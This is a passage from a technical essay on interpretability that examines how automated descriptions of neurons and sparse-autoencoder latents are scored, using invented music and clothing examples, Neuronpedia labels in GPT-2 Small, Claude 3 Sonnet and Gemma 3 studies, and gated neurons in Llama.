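All three columns have an average of 4. The real activations differ from it by −4, −2, 2, 1 and 3, and the predictions from "music" differ by −4, 2, 1, 0 and 1. The products of the paired differences add up to 17, and the squared differences add up to 34 for the real activations and 22 for the predictions, so "music" scores 17 / √(34 × 22), or 0.62. The narrower description scores 0.97.

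Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in detail. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change when using the predictions}}{\text{change when using the neuron's average}}$$

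Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions no better than the neuron's average would score 0. This test took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which agreed with it reasonably well. They also found that people tended to prefer higher-scoring descriptions.

### Low scores, especially in later layers

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 neurons. GPT-4's explanations of them scored only 0.15 on average, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI's summary reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700. Both figures are under 1% of the total.

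Scores fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. If clause-level features are mainly in the middle layers, few would be among the well-described neurons. But a low score can also mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor description. Humans wrote better ones, and OpenAI's researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. They thought most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting.

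Bills and colleagues looked for more interesting neurons partly by comparing each neuron's activity with the predictions of a lookup table, which predicts the neuron's activation on a token from its average on that token, whatever the context. The table should work well for a neuron that detects the word "violin" and badly for one that tracks a description. This method found many neurons, including some for similes. A simile neuron is close to a clause-level feature, since "like" often appears outside similes, but the researchers mention these neurons only briefly and don't establish whether they stay active through the whole simile.

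The same top examples could also produce quite different descriptions. Lee and colleagues tried several formats for presenting the examples to GPT-4, and for one neuron in layer 42 they list "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement", "conversational phrases or idioms commonly used in spoken English" and "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions". The first is about meaning, the second about style and the third about grammar. Human raters scored the first highest (4.8, against 2.6 and 3.6), but a rating based on top examples can't replace testing the description on new sentences.

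Low scores might also mean that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Bills and colleagues looked for directions in layer 10 that would score higher. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activity, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the procedure selects for directions that are easy for GPT-4 to describe, and it doesn't test whether the model uses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions in BERT often had top examples with a clear pattern.

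### How "music" can get a high score

"Music" is a poor description of the invented neuron, which does not respond to most mentions of music. The description scored 0.62 on the violin sentence. Bills and colleagues, however, calculated many of their scores on a mix of top and random excerpts. Random excerpts rarely mention music, so the neuron is usually inactive on them, both descriptions predict zero, and the score goes up.

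The table below shows how the invented scores change when a second five-word sentence follows the first. The neuron is inactive throughout each added sentence. Given the explanation "music", GPT-4 predicts 6 on "violin" and 5 on "teacher" in the last row, and zero otherwise.

| Text | Score for "music" | Score for "how music sounds" |
|---|---|---|
| The violin sentence alone | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| With "Parking is free on Sundays" | 0.84 | 0.99 |
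| With "The violin teacher moved house" | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The sentence about parking raises the score for "music" above 0.8, the level OpenAI used for well-explained neurons. Only the sentence about the violin teacher reveals the problem, and random text seldom contains sentences like it, just as it seldom contained a shirt on a washing line in the clothing example.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but it will probably get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random excerpts.

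A high score may not require predicting which words activate the neuron. In the invented example, predicting the same activation for all five words of the violin sentence and zero for the parking sentence would score 0.74. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a similar problem in OpenAI's released data for 400 neurons. The files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, so Chen tried a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest. This rule scored 0.227 on average without using the descriptions, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

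GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this rule. But the comparison shows that a score of around 0.2 is weak evidence that a description identifies the right words. This matters for clause-level features, which have to switch on and off within a passage. Chen also calculated a correlation that counts only differences within excerpts, which was 0.143 for GPT-4's predictions.

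### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and tested them in two ways. For the first test, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. When they checked the results by hand, more than 95% of the sentences were valid.

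On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the text that made it fire fit the description. The real pairings of neurons and descriptions had an F1 of 0.56 and random pairings had an F1 of zero, so the descriptions did contain information. But they were often wrong about when a neuron would fire. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one described as responding to color-related words did not fire on "magenta" but fired in a sentence about opening a bakery.

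The test counted any activation above zero as firing, which was stricter than OpenAI's claim that these descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A higher threshold would probably have excluded some unrelated text, but it would also have missed more text that fits the descriptions. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't predict a better result (the correlation was −0.1).

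Their second test was an intervention. Suppose researchers give the model "The year after 2023 is" but set some of its neurons to the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should output 2001. Huang and colleagues used tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places to compare three ways of choosing which neurons to change.

Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks. For numbers, they had more effect than random neurons but much less than neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by this correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The tasks could therefore detect neurons that mattered, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them.

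These tasks all depended on particular words, so they don't show how neurons for descriptive clauses would behave. Testing a music neuron would require a task in which the next word depends on how the music sounds, and a description of the neuron precise enough to check. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and a description such as "words related to music" doesn't specify whether the neuron should fire on a violin teacher's address.

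### Transluce's describer for Llama neurons

The research lab Transluce later described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Llama's gated neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so the lab gave each neuron two descriptions. One neuron's lowest activations were on text about the west coast of the United States, and some of its highest were on mentions of the east coast and the eastern Sierra.

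Choi and colleagues generated many candidate descriptions and kept the best. For each candidate, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 10 to 20 top examples with the most active tokens highlighted, varying the examples to get different descriptions. For one neuron in the last layer, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

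Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations from a description, because scoring this many candidates with a large model would have been too expensive. They tested each candidate on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones that hadn't been used to write it.

Choi and colleagues then generated 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons, kept the highest-scoring one for each sign, and trained GPT-4o-mini to produce such descriptions from top examples. The trained model's best of 50 descriptions matched the original model's best of 150. For the published database, they used the trained model's best of 25, at about $0.046 per neuron. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

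To compare the automated descriptions with human ones, a member of the team spent six hours describing 100 neurons. Choi and colleagues scored both sets on new text:

| Model that predicted the activations | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| The trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without special training | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated system kept its advantage when the scoring model hadn't learned from automated descriptions, so the advantage doesn't come only from the scorer preferring a familiar style. However, the automated system had 25 attempts per neuron while the human made about three, so the human might have won with an equal number.

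The 0.61 isn't directly comparable with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, because the models, texts and scorers were all different. The pattern across layers also differed. Llama's scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so low scores in later layers aren't inevitable.

The "music" problem remains, because Choi and colleagues also scored descriptions on top examples and random text. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that a good score should also reward a description for predicting the related contexts where a neuron stays inactive.

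### Other ways to get a misleading score

Two common alternatives to simulation give a language model a simpler task. In detection, the model predicts whether a text activates the unit. In fuzzing, it receives a text with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens fit the description. Both methods cost less than simulation. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million SAE latents with its system would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

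Unfortunately, the way a test marks or crops its examples can give away the answer. Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the most active token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark was right 97.9% of the time, after giving active and inactive examples equal weight, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code.)

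Chen found little sign that the models used this shortcut. When Chen cut the text at random places and ran a simulation test with a commercial scorer called Jev, the correct descriptions scored 0.331, while shuffled descriptions, which belonged to other latents, scored 0.013. The correct descriptions clearly helped, but the comparison with shuffled ones was needed to show this.

Scores, like descriptions, can also depend on which random sample of a corpus the examples come from. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores for Pythia-160M, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who searches thousands of units for a high-scoring "music" label should therefore rescore the best match on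 a new sample.

### Several descriptions, and descriptions of effects

A single description can't cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) quotes Bills and colleagues' remark that many neurons activate on "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". Some newer methods therefore produce several descriptions for each unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives three for a neuron in GPT-2 XL's final block: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words like "a" before certain nouns. *NeuronScope* splits a neuron's activating texts into groups, then generates and scores a description for each group.

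Two labels would be more useful than "sensory language" for a neuron that responds to descriptions of both music and food. But a long enough list of labels could fit almost any set of examples, and the groups of examples may partly reflect which topics the corpus contains, so each label needs to be tested on new text.

A description of what activates a unit may also reveal little about how the unit affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes units by that effect. One method increases a unit's activation and records which tokens become more likely. Another, which needs less compute, uses the direct logit effects that Elhage and colleagues used for their base64 neuron. These descriptions predicted the results of steering better than descriptions based on activating text, and combining the two did best overall.

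*ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for the two kinds of description. In response to one, a language model describes what the activating texts have in common. That prompt includes a reminder that activations can depend only on earlier words. In response to the other, the model describes which continuations the neuron promotes or suppresses. For a music neuron, the first description might be "descriptions of how music sounds" and the second "adjectives for tone".

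### What now counts as a good description

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that it is becoming standard to evaluate descriptions by combining predictions of activity, tests on activating text and tests of causal effects.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example of current practice in testing activity. It uses both strong and weak activations to write descriptions, and tests them on separate articles. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. The test includes random text on which the described latent is inactive, as well as inactive examples on which another latent with a similar output direction fires. If a general music latent had an output direction close to that of the "how music sounds" latent, this method could automatically find sentences like the one about the violin teacher.

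Another test is to write new text from the description and check whether it activates the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tried this with a latent that Neuronpedia labeled as responding to web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the latent at all, but text written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The "music" label might partly pass this test, because some text about music describes how it sounds. The number of new texts that fail to activate the unit therefore matters, as well as how strongly the best one activates it.

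A feature can fail to activate on some descriptions that its label should cover, even when the label is sensible. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, gives the example of a "flower" feature that activates on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Anthropic's researchers often saw such failures when they compared pairs of prompts. The example is closer to descriptive clauses than anything in the GPT-2 XL results, but it illustrates a problem with labels rather than reporting a study of a particular flower feature.

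A good description of the invented music neuron would be something like "active while a clause describes how music sounds, but not on other mentions of music". A researcher could test both parts of this description, and would report the neuron's effect on the output separately.

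## Music, clothing and sound features in sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe, so many researchers look for features in the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Neuronpedia includes latents labeled as responding to music, clothing, sounds and writing on objects. These latents are the most direct public evidence on descriptive clauses, but their labels are mostly untested. Anthropic's researchers tested other latents much more thoroughly, such as those for Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge.

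### How an SAE separates features that share neurons

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a vector of activations $x$, from an MLP layer or the residual stream, and computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction $d_i$ per latent, in proportion to its activation, plus a constant vector $b$:

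$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of activation vectors:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared distance measures the decoder's error in rebuilding the vector. The other term penalizes activity, so most latents end up inactive on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of $d_i$ because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction.

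Suppose a layer has only two neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the model uses them for three features. Descriptions of clothing set the neurons to (5, 0), descriptions of sounds to (0, 5) and descriptions of music to (3, 4). Both neurons are polysemantic, but three latents can separate the features:

| Latent | Encoder | On (5, 0) | On (0, 5) | On (3, 4) | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
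| Clothing | ReLU($n_1 - n_2$) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Sound | ReLU($n_2 - 1.5n_1$) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Music | ReLU($2.5n_1 + 2.5n_2 - 12.5$) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The decoder rebuilds (3, 4) as 5 times the music direction, (0.6, 0.8). It could instead add 3 times the clothing direction to 4 times the sound direction, but the penalty would then be 7λ rather than 5λ. The lower penalty makes a separate music latent worthwhile.

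This only works if the features rarely occur together. A clause that activated the clothing feature at strength 3 and the sound feature at strength 4 would also set the neurons to (3, 4), and the SAE would wrongly detect music.

Anthropic's researchers turned to SAEs partly because they had given up on training models to have monosemantic neurons, which was the aim of SoLU. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain the problem using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. To adapt their example, suppose every passage describes music, clothing, a sound or some writing, equally often, and a different word follows each. If the neuron fires only for music, the model predicts perfectly after music and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both music and clothing, the model always guesses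 between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore tends to make the neuron polysemantic, even though there is no superposition. An SAE doesn't necessarily have this problem, because its training minimizes squared error instead of the error in predicting words.

### Testing a latent at every level of activation

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They mainly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents. They divided the range from zero to each latent's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them, instead of relying on top examples.

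One latent responds to Arabic script, which is easy to check because a program can recognize Arabic characters. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5, so someone who looked only at the top examples would have thought the latent responded almost only to Arabic script.

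The latent also missed some Arabic text. It often failed to fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but another latent fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the first latent's activity and the presence of Arabic script was 0.74.

The researchers had trained the SAE without any information about the model's output, so the output was an independent check. The latent raised the logits of Arabic characters, and ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was equivalent to the latent. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic in its top 20 examples, and just one of those examples contained it. When the researchers trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, an SAE for that model had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

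The team had chosen this latent because it was easy to test. To check more typical ones, one member scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The scores reflect only one person's judgment, and the team had left out 460 latents that were never or almost never active.

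Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A latent for clothing described in many different words would therefore be much better evidence of what a model has learned than a latent for the word "coat", which might be no evidence at all.

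Most of the one-layer model's latents responded either to a kind of text, such as DNA sequences, or to one word in one kind of context. Neither group is clause-level. One of the larger SAEs had more than 100 latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts.

### Latents in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

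"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested specificity on four latents with obvious interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each latent, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that strongly activated a latent were highly consistent with its interpretation. Texts that activated it weakly matched less closely but were often about something related, such as other San Francisco landmarks for the bridge latent.

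Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how often a latent fails to fire on text that fits its description. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation in every language. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and Claude 3 Opus was better at explaining the latents and predicting their activity.

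The steering results were striking. The researchers set a latent to a multiple of the highest activation they had observed:

| Latent | Multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have |
| Errors in code | 3 | Reported an error in correct code |
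| Errors in code | −5 | Gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug |
| Functions that add | 5 | Explained a multiplication function as addition |

None of these settings was within the latents' normal range.

The latent that comes closest to a clause-level feature responds when someone expresses a need or wish to be alone. Its top examples include "He needs some time to himself" and "I just need space to think", neither of which contains "alone". A separate latent fires on the word "alone". In the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the first latent becomes active at "alone" and stays active afterwards. A clause-level feature should behave this way, because the words before "alone" could have led to many other wishes. Ablation also suggests that the model uses this latent, since it and a latent for sadness had the largest effects on whether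 the model gave "sad" a higher probability than "happy" as the next word.

This is still evidence about a similar feature, because wanting to be alone is a state of mind rather than something a clause describes as seen or heard. Templeton and colleagues also didn't report how often the latent fires on expressions of this wish, or on sentences like "He lives alone and hates it", which contain the word "alone" but don't express the wish.

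A latent can be very active without having much effect. For a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The most active clothing latent in a sentence about a coat might therefore not matter for the model's prediction.

### Music and sound latents in GPT-2 Small

Neuronpedia hosts SAE latents from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks. For each latent, it shows one or two labels written by a language model and a list of the tokens whose logits the latent raises most.

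These lists can hint at where a latent is active because of how GPT-2 splits text. A token that starts a new word usually includes the space before it, so a token without a leading space usually continues the previous word. A latent that promotes "tracks" without a leading space may therefore be active on "sound", where the next token could complete "soundtracks". But lists for middle layers can be meaningless, and neither a label nor a list can show whether a latent stays active through a clause, so the readings below are guesses.

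| Layer | Label | Some of the tokens it raises | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Musical instruments and parts of clothing | "eers", "eer", "arist", "uit" | Parts of words |
| 8 | Words related to sound and audio technology | "tracks", "sound", "louder", "headphones" | "sound" and related words |
| 8 | Mentions of music and related concepts | "lyrics", "genres", "concerts", "festivals" | "music" and related words |
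| 8 | Sounds and noises, often loud or disturbing | "echoing", "gunshots", "footsteps", "roar" | Noise words, or possibly clauses about noise |

The layer-6 latent is probably active partway through words that the tokenizer has split. The tokens it raises include "eering" and "ierrez", the ends of words like "engineering" and "Gutierrez", and nothing in the list suggests that it responds to descriptions of music or clothes. Its Neuronpedia label makes it look like a mixture of two of the categories, possibly because its top examples included pieces of the names of instruments and garments, which GPT-3.5 then described as if the whole words mattered.

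The latent that Neuronpedia labels as sound and audio technology promotes the tokens "tracks" and "bite", both without a leading space. These complete "soundtracks" and "soundbite", so the latent is probably active on the word "sound". It also promotes tokens such as "headphones" and "amplification", which suggests that it responds to a wider group of audio words. This could also fit a topic detector, but not a detector of clauses that describe how something sounds.

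The music latent seems even more closely tied to a word. Neuronpedia lists "genres", "festivals", "notation" and "composer" among the latent's tokens, which all often follow "music". One of its labels is 'references to the word "music" or related terms'. It is active on about one token in 1,500. To support a clause-level reading, the latent would also have to respond to "the left hand alone, slow and very soft", which contains no music words.

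The latent for noises is more promising. Neuronpedia lists "echoing", "footsteps" and "emanating" among the latent's tokens, and all three could occur in a description of noises coming from a cellar. But the latent might respond only to words such as "bang" and "scream". The earlier test sentence, in which something "like gravel turning in a bucket" comes through a wall, would help to show whether it does, because the sentence describes a noise without naming one.

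Some labels are probably wrong. Neuronpedia has a layer-6 latent labeled "onomatopoeic words or phrases related to sounds". The tokens it makes more likely include "itness", "avored" and "oster", which would complete "fitness", "favored" and "foster". The latent may respond to the letter "f" at the start of a word, and its label may come from top examples that contained spelled-out noises such as "pfft".

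### Worn clothing and written inscriptions

Neuronpedia labels one layer 8 latent "phrases that describe clothing or items being worn", but the latent doesn't raise the logits of any garment words. The tokens it promotes most are "stood", "drawn", "draw", "holding", "regard" and "impunity". These make sense as continuations of "with", as in "withstood", "withdrawn" and "with impunity".

The latent most likely responds to the word "with" in descriptions of what someone is wearing. In "She wore a long grey coat with brass buttons", it would be active on "with" but probably not on "brass" or "buttons". Its activity would depend on what the clause describes, but it would still be a latent for one word in context, like the one-layer model's latents for "the". If other latents respond to the other words in such clauses, GPT-2 Small could represent what someone is wearing without a single clause-level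 latent for it.

Another layer-8 latent, which Neuronpedia labels as clothing and accessories, raises "clothes", "shirt", "underwear" and "robes". It could detect garment words or the topic of clothing. A layer-6 latent with a more specific label, about wearing things on the body, also raises garment words. But Neuronpedia lists it as active on 18.9% of all tokens, which would make it far too broad to represent clothing.

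That figure is probably wrong. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the study that produced this SAE, reports an average of 69.4 active latents per token out of about 26,000 in use, so the average latent should be active on about 0.27% of tokens. Neuronpedia also lists another latent from the same SAE, for copyright notices, as active on 10.5% of tokens, which is just as implausible.

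A layer-7 latent that Neuronpedia labels as markings or designs on objects raises the logits of "parchment", "billboards", "toast" and "forehead". These words name things people can write or draw on, but have little else in common. The latent could be active on "on" in phrases like "written on", where the next word names a surface. In that case it would mostly predict the next word, but it would depend on an earlier verb.

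A layer-9 latent is the best candidate for a clause-level feature. Neuronpedia labels it as signs, banners or labels that contain written messages, and nearly all the tokens it makes more likely begin with a quotation mark. That would fit a latent that is active just before the message, after words like "a banner reading". A clause-level feature for written text should also stay active during the message, while a latent that only predicts the quotation mark should switch off once the mark appears. Measuring the latent's activation on each token of "The card on the door said BACK AT NOON" would help to distinguish these two possibilities, especially since that message has no quotation marks.

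An MLP neuron in layer 6 might respond to written text. Its labels on Neuronpedia include "descriptions of texts and signs" and "verbs describing information in texts, on signs", but GPT-4 Turbo labeled it as "words related to counting, quantities, or measurements". Both interpretations could be partly right if the neuron responds to verbs like "reads", which can be used for both signs and thermometers. None of the labels has a score, so the only basis for choosing between them is how plausible they sound.

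### Perceptual features in Gemma 3

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) studied how language models understand abstract words and included a systematic search for latents related to the senses. The search started with 426 nouns, including ten each for sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. For each noun, a language model wrote ten riddle-like sentences that ended with it. The researchers removed the noun and recorded the latents of two Gemma 3 models at the last remaining token. They kept latents that were typically active for at least five nouns in the same category.

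Chlapanis and colleagues then compared these latents' activity with people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how closely each noun relates to sound or color. For most scales, the best latent had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the ratings. Picking the best of many latents inflates these correlations somewhat, but luck can't explain them, because with 751 nouns even the best of 100,000 unrelated latents would be unlikely to exceed 0.2.

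They also steered Gemma 3 4B with the best latent for each kind of content while it listed properties of abstract nouns. The sensory latent increased sensory and motor properties by 5.3%, and the social latent increased social properties by 14.7%. The researchers regard the steering only as a check on their interpretations.

A latent can correlate with ratings of sensory content without representing the senses in general. The sensory latent that Chlapanis and colleagues describe in most detail had a correlation of 0.575, but it seems to respond to edible food. A latent that correlated with ratings for sound might likewise respond only to musical instruments or alarms.

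The study's method also makes it hard to tell whether a latent was tracking the description or preparing to output the noun. The riddles for nouns related to hearing were themselves about hearing, so a latent that was active at the end of one could have been doing either. Researchers could separate the two by using sentences that describe a sound but end just before an unrelated word, such as "After all that banging, she finally sat down to eat her". They would also need to record the latents at every token, because they can't tell from the last token alone whether a latent was active throughout the description.

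### Objections to using latents as units

The latents an SAE finds depend on how many it has. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest, a pattern known as feature splitting. Something similar may happen with music in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In a Neuronpedia SAE with 1,536 latents, one latent has a broad label covering song titles, albums and artists. In another with 24,576 latents, one is labelled for the word "music" and another for lyrics and song-related words. These labels suggest splitting but don't prove it.

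Splitting is less of a problem if researchers treat related latents as a group. The San Francisco latents pointed in similar directions, so researchers can use direction to find similar latents and test them together. Whether the model has a music latent may be the wrong question, because the answer depends on the size of the SAE.

Templeton and colleagues also found a rough rule for how large an SAE has to be. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly lower than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of latents in use. For 24,576 latents, that is about once in 25,000 tokens. The invented rate of one description of worn clothing per 1,000 sentences would be close to this threshold if sentences averaged 20 tokens. However, they tested the rule on the names of elements, cities, animals and foods, so it might not hold for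 features that no single word expresses.

Absorption is a less obvious problem, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs where both should fire. Suppose the word "coat" always adds two perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the activations, one for clothing and one for coats. Using a separate latent for each gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the coat latent's direction includes both, it can reconstruct their sum alone, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training would then push the clothing latent to stay inactive on "coat", even though it fires on other garments.

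The Arabic latent does not fire on "al-", apparently because another latent carries that information. Bricken and colleagues checked which other latents fired where it did not. Researchers should do the same before concluding that a clothing latent misses descriptions of coats, because the information might be in another latent.

SAEs also miss some of the information in the activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may have been missing. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions kept 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to the model's predictions, or 94.5% with 131,072 latents. Latents can also activate too weakly. In the two-neuron example, the correct music activation is 5, but the loss for an activation of $f$ is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest when $f = 5 - \lambda/2$.

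Some latents may also help to rebuild the activations while having little effect on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares ordinary SAEs with ones trained to preserve that output. When both degraded the model's predictions by about the same amount, the ordinary SAE needed 69.4 active latents per token and the output-trained SAE needed 27.5.

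An incomplete SAE can still contain useful latents, and researchers can test any of them by ablation or steering. But failing to find a latent that responds to descriptions of music would be weak evidence that the model has no such feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

A deeper objection is that some concepts may not be single directions. A model might represent the loudness of a described sound, from a whisper to an explosion, as a position along a curve. An SAE would then need several latents to cover the curve, each for a limited range of loudness. A larger SAE wouldn't fix this, although the result might look like feature splitting.

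*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) looks for concepts without assuming that they are directions. It groups residual-stream vectors from nine models into clusters, which can be curved. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judged 45.7% of the clusters to be about meaning and 45.1% about syntax. But in a typical layer, more than half of the tokens belonged to no cluster, so this method also leaves a lot out. The paper uses the clusters to compare layers and models, but doesn't test whether they explain a model's behavior better than SAE latents do. For now, it seems reasonable to keep using latents while remembering that several may be parts of one concept.

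### From decomposing models to translating their activity

Confidence in sparse autoencoders has fallen since 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

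Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

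A tool that translates activations into text might turn the activations at "brass" into "a description of someone's coat" without researchers having to find a clothing latent. They would still have to test that text, as they did with GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, because it could be a plausible guess from the surrounding words. Even a correct translation wouldn't show whether the information was in one neuron, in one latent or spread over many.

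## Neurons in recent Llama and Gemma models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have faults, and every new model needs a new one. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers therefore went back to neurons, which are part of the model and need no extra training. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) cite several studies in which SAEs did not always beat simpler methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that recent work on how models compute their answers had not properly compared SAE latents with neurons.

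Most of this evidence concerns grammar, facts and the prediction of particular words. A few examples from a small Gemma model come closest to descriptive clauses. Some of its units seem to respond to music releases or sounds of distress.

### Gated neurons and their four sign combinations

Neurons in the SoLU, GPT-2 and Pythia models have one input vector each. Neurons in Llama and Gemma have two, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. In Llama, a neuron adds this to the residual stream:

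$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot r) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot r) \times w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This design is called SwiGLU. The neuron's activation is the product of the first two factors. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, never lower than about −0.28. Gemma uses GeLU instead of Swish, which makes little difference here.

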